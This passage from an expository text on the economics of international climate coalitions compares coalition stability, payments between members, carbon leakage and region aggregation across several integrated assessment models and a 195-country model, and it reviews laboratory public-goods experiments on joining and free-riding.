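Eighteen of the 63 coalitions would do better by leaving if there were no payments. With payments, none would, but some would lose very little. For example, the five regions other than the former Soviet Union would lose only $47 billion, or 0.012% of their joint payoff, if they left together.

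Which regions pay and which receive depends on the calibration. In the 1999 simulation, the rest of the world gains $5,096 billion from cooperation before payments, which is more than the whole world gains. Under the payment rule, it would have to pay the other regions at least $898 billion. In the later simulation, it receives money, while the United States switches from receiving to paying. Between the two studies, the exponent of the damage functions fell from 3 to 2, and the discount rate for China and the rest of the world rose from 1.5% to 3%. The modellers also updated their projections of population and technology.

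The worths that Bréchet and colleagues report show that all 57 coalitions of two or more regions gain by acting as one, whereas half of the partial coalitions in Fan and Wang's four-agent example lose. Some of the gains are tiny, such as the $11 billion that the United States and the European Union together gain over three centuries.

### The same coalitions under the other test

That pair is the only coalition in the updated CWS that is both internally and externally stable without payments. With payments, all 35 coalitions of two or three regions can give each member at least what it would get by leaving on its own, as can 10 of the 15 with four regions and one of the six with five. The grand coalition can't, although it passes the core test in the same model. The two tests differ only in the assumed response of the other regions to a departure.

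Only one five-region coalition passes, and it leaves out the European Union. Europe suffers heavily from warming in this model, so a coalition that included it would have to make deeper and more expensive cuts. The coalition without Europe still achieves nearly as much world welfare as the grand coalition.

As in the four-agent example, who joins a coalition matters more than how many join. A coalition of China, the former Soviet Union and the "rest of the world" region reduces atmospheric carbon about as much as a coalition of all regions except the rest of the world, and it raises world welfare more. A coalition of the industrialised regions with Kyoto Protocol targets achieves almost nothing.

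When Bréchet and colleagues raised the damage exponent by 50%, the gain from full cooperation tripled. The grand coalition still passed the core test, but six smaller coalitions could no longer keep their members even with payments. Assuming a slower decline in the carbon intensity of China's economy changed the gain by only about 1%.

### Five models compared

A result that holds under new parameters may still depend on the structure of one model. *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues, 2015) therefore tests internal and external stability in five models, each of which treats the coalition as a single player. The table shows the best results that any coalition achieved, and the largest coalition doesn't always have the highest gain. In the columns with payments, coalitions don't have to be externally stable.

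| Model | Regions | Damage in 2100 without cooperation (% of output) | Largest stable coalition, no payments | Highest share of possible gain | Largest with payments | Highest share with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 11 | 5.8 | 3 | 9% | 6 | 47% |
| STACO | 12 | 7.8 | 2 | 3% | 9 | 68% |
| CWS | 6 | 3.2 | 2 | 77% | 6 | 100% |
| WITCH | 13 | 9.3 | 2 | 5% | 4 | 38% |
| RICE | 6 | 1.6 | None | – | 2 | 11% |

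For WITCH, which models the energy system in detail and takes long to solve, Lessmann and colleagues tested only seven coalitions.

In all five models, stable coalitions without payments have at most three members, and they achieve much only in CWS. Payments designed to stop members from leaving raise the achievable gain in every model. Lessmann and colleagues conclude that coalitions with such payments achieve about half or more of what full cooperation would, but this overstates the results for WITCH and RICE.

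Other kinds of payment usually make cooperation harder. In MICA, 54 coalitions are internally stable without payments, but only 4 are if members trade emission permits allocated by population, and only 6 if the permits are allocated by past emissions. In STACO, the number falls from 23 to 9 and 3, respectively. These rules often take money from members that need to be paid, and they transfer too much. In MICA, the payments needed to keep members from leaving average $18 billion, while permits based on population would transfer $219 billion. In CWS, however, permits based on past emissions raise the number of internally stable coalitions from 5 to 16.

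The models are largely similar in where they estimate abatement to be cheap, with China and India always among the cheapest places. They differ in which countries warming harms most, and therefore in which countries would stay in a coalition. A coalition of the mainly rich countries of the OECD is not internally stable in any of the five models. Europe would want to stay in all five, but the United States would stay only in the two where its damages are the highest in the coalition. A forecast that a particular country will join is therefore no more reliable than the damage estimate for that country.

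Results for the grand coalition also differ between versions of the same model. Bréchet and colleagues found that payments can't keep all six regions together in CWS, but in the later version that Lessmann and colleagues use, they can. The later version has a damage exponent of 3 instead of 2 and a discount rate of 1.5% in every region. Neither change alone seems to explain the different result, because Bréchet and colleagues' main results didn't change when they varied the exponent or the discount rate, but the two changes together may.

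### Leakage and fuel prices

In the example with five identical countries, outsiders cancelled 37.5% of a pair's cuts. This leakage is much lower in the calibrated models. For the OECD coalition in MICA, CWS and RICE, each outside region offsets less than 1% of the cuts. STACO has no leakage because its marginal damages are constant. Low leakage helps explain why every coalition in the updated CWS gains by acting as one agent.

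Leakage reaches 16% in WITCH, mainly because the oil price falls when the coalition burns less oil, and outsiders then buy more. The basic pollution game leaves out this effect. *The incentives to participate in and the stability of international climate coalitions*, another study based on WITCH, finds that the grand coalition would be profitable as a whole, but that neither it nor any smaller coalition large enough to matter for the climate appears stable.

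Fuel prices can also encourage cooperation, since countries that import fuel benefit when it gets cheaper. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his co-authors estimate that a self-enforcing coalition of importers such as the European Union and China could raise $66 billion a year to reward governments in poorer countries for cutting emissions. This would reduce emissions by 1,060 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and save the poorer countries another $19 billion a year through lower fuel prices.

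### Regions that are themselves coalitions

CWS gives an unusually good result without payments because of how it divides the world. The best stable pair includes the "rest of the world", a region that contains most of humanity. Stable coalitions achieve up to 77% of the possible gain with that region, but no more than 21% without it. The model assumes that the region acts as one agent, although it consists of well over a hundred countries and, unlike the European Union, has no common institutions.

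Suppose a modeller merges regions in this way in the identical-regions example, treating five of the ten as one player that maximises their total welfare. World welfare without a treaty is then 235 instead of 95, so 35% of the gain from cooperation already appears in the model without any agreement. Such merging may also partly explain why regions acting alone do so well in the 1999 simulation.

Merging changes the stability test too. When all ten regions decide separately, no coalition of more than three can keep its members, and payments don't help because the regions are identical. With the five merged, consider a coalition of the merged player and three others:

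- Its total welfare is 8 × 34 = 272.
- The merged player would get 5 × 23.5 = 117.5 by leaving.
- Each of the other three would get 51.5 by leaving, or 154.5 altogether.

The amounts needed to keep every member in the coalition add up to exactly 272, so a coalition covering eight of the ten regions is just barely stable with suitable payments. The merger removes most of the opportunities to free-ride because the five merged regions cannot leave separately.

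Models with more regions reduce this problem but don't remove it. The comparison of five models would be more informative if they all used the same regions, since the different regions explain part of the difference in results.

### A world of 195 equal countries

*Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) models 195 countries instead of large merged regions. It uses Ray and Vohra's method, in which a country considering leaving a coalition predicts how all the others will regroup. The main model has oil and gas, coal and green energy, and a simpler version has no exhaustible fuel.

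The cooperation index is the share of global damage that a country takes into account, averaged over all countries. A member of a coalition of m countries takes into account m/195 of the damage. In the identical-regions example, the index equals total abatement as a share of what the grand coalition would abate.

| Model | Discount factor per year | Coalition sizes | Share of damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
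| Main model | 0.999 | 177, 15, 2, 1 | 83% |
| Main model | 0.985 | 64, 64, 64, 1, 1, 1 | 32% |
| No exhaustible fuel | 0.999 | 168, 27 | 76% |
| No exhaustible fuel | 0.985 | 125, 25, 25, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 45% |

Under the internal and external stability test, no coalition of more than two members is stable in the same models, which leaves the share at about 0.5%. The expected response to a departure therefore matters as much here as it did with ten identical regions.

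The results for the lower discount factor are hard to accept. They come from lists of the numbers of countries at which everyone cooperates, and for the main model that list is 1, 4, 16 and 64. This implies that two identical countries on their own would not cooperate, even though they can't do worse by maximising their total payoff and sharing it equally than by acting separately. For the same reason, two of the coalitions of 64 should gain by merging. The lists for the higher discount factor don't have this problem.

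Even those results are sensitive to the number of countries. By the same method, 177 countries would all cooperate in the main model, but 176 would split into coalitions of 96, 52, 15, 8, 4 and 1, and the share of damage they took into account would fall from 100% to 39%.

The countries are also equal shares of world totals. Vosooghi and colleagues allow them to differ in capital and productivity, but these differences don't affect which coalitions form in their model. They give every country the same damage coefficient, although differences in damages cause much of the disagreement among the five models above. Their results therefore show how farsightedness can affect coalitions in a calibrated economy, but not which real countries would join. *Climate coalitions with sophisticated policy makers* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2026) again finds that much larger coalitions can hold,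 alongside smaller ones, in a calibrated model with one exhaustible and one inexhaustible energy sector.

### Experiments on joining a coalition

Calibrated models assume that governments choose the option with the highest payoff. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do so. The usual experiment is a public goods game, in which each player divides some money between a private account and a common fund that benefits everyone. Kolstad (2011), in *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences*, explains the theory in terms of the marginal per capita return, r, which is the amount a player gets back from each dollar he or she contributes. A coalition gains by contributing only if it has at least 1/r members. As in Karp and Simon's example with constant costs, the smallest such coalition is the stable one.

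For example, suppose four players have $10 each and r is 0.4. If two contribute everything, each gets back $8, so a pair isn't worth forming. If three contribute, each gets $12 and the outsider ends up with $22. If all four contribute, each gets $16, but any of them could get $22 by staying out. The theory therefore predicts a coalition of three and one free-rider.

In an experiment published in 2009, Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl let groups of four set up an institution that would force its members to contribute. Participants first chose whether to join, and those who joined then decided whether to put it into effect. Groups often set one up, and contributions rose. Most of these institutions included all four players, because people were unwilling to set one up that let someone else free-ride.

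This behaviour resembles the gamma forecast, but it seems to come from a dislike of free-riding rather than from the patience that Chander's defence of the forecast relies on.

In an experiment by Nicholas Burger and Kolstad, coalitions grew as the return rose, although in theory they should have shrunk.

Astrid Dannenberg, Andreas Lange and Bodo Sturm (2014) compared different rules for setting members' contributions. When the rules required members to maximise their joint payoff, few people joined, as the theory predicts. Requiring smaller contributions did not attract more members, although the theory of modest targets predicts that it should. Participation and contributions both rose when each member proposed a minimum and the lowest proposal became binding. This supports the STACO result in favour of the lowest proposal, but suggests that people also care about who sets the target.

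Kolstad shows that stable coalitions can be smaller when players also care about fairness and the total payoff, because fewer members may be needed to make contributing worthwhile. For example, with ten players and a return of 0.2, a selfish coalition needs five members. If the coalition also counts outsiders' gains at a quarter of its members' own, four members are enough, so a fifth could leave without stopping the others from contributing. Kolstad also finds that coalitions are more likely to be stable when their members are similarly wealthy, although payments between members can remove this difference.

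### Whether members act as one without being forced

Members cannot break the agreement in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, where the institution forces them to contribute, or when Dannenberg and colleagues require them to maximise their joint payoff. These experiments therefore test who joins a coalition, but do not test whether its members would choose to act as a single agent.

Games without enforcement are more informative about that assumption. Kolstad describes a 2008 experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which two players each chose whether to cooperate. If both defected, each got 2. If only one defected, that player got 7 and the other got 1. The cooperation rate was 15% when mutual cooperation gave each player 4, 45% when it gave them 5, and 70% when it gave them 6.

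People were therefore more likely to act in their joint interest when they had less to gain by defecting. A player who defected against a cooperator could raise their payoff by 75% in the first version, 40% in the second and 17% in the third. In the grand coalition of four identical regions, a region that abates 1 instead of 4 can raise its payoff by 56%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a modeller should not expect such a coalition to act as one agent without enforcement.

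Kolstad cites a review which found that people free-ride more as they repeat a public goods game, but that communication helps them cooperate. The proportion of participants who contribute nothing ranges from 23% in one experiment to an average of 73% in another review.

### From students to governments

Participants in these experiments, often students, play for small sums, know the payoffs exactly and decide for themselves. Governments answer to voters and legislators, disagree about the damage they face and bargain over many years. The experiments on elected representatives showed that people can behave differently when they decide on behalf of a group. The coalition sizes in these experiments are therefore not estimates of how many countries will sign a treaty, although the results can reveal motives that a model has left out.

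One of these motives, the reluctance to cooperate while others free-ride, has a parallel among states in the US Senate's Byrd–Hagel resolution. But the other industrialised countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol without the United States, whereas groups in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues seldom went ahead when one player stayed out.
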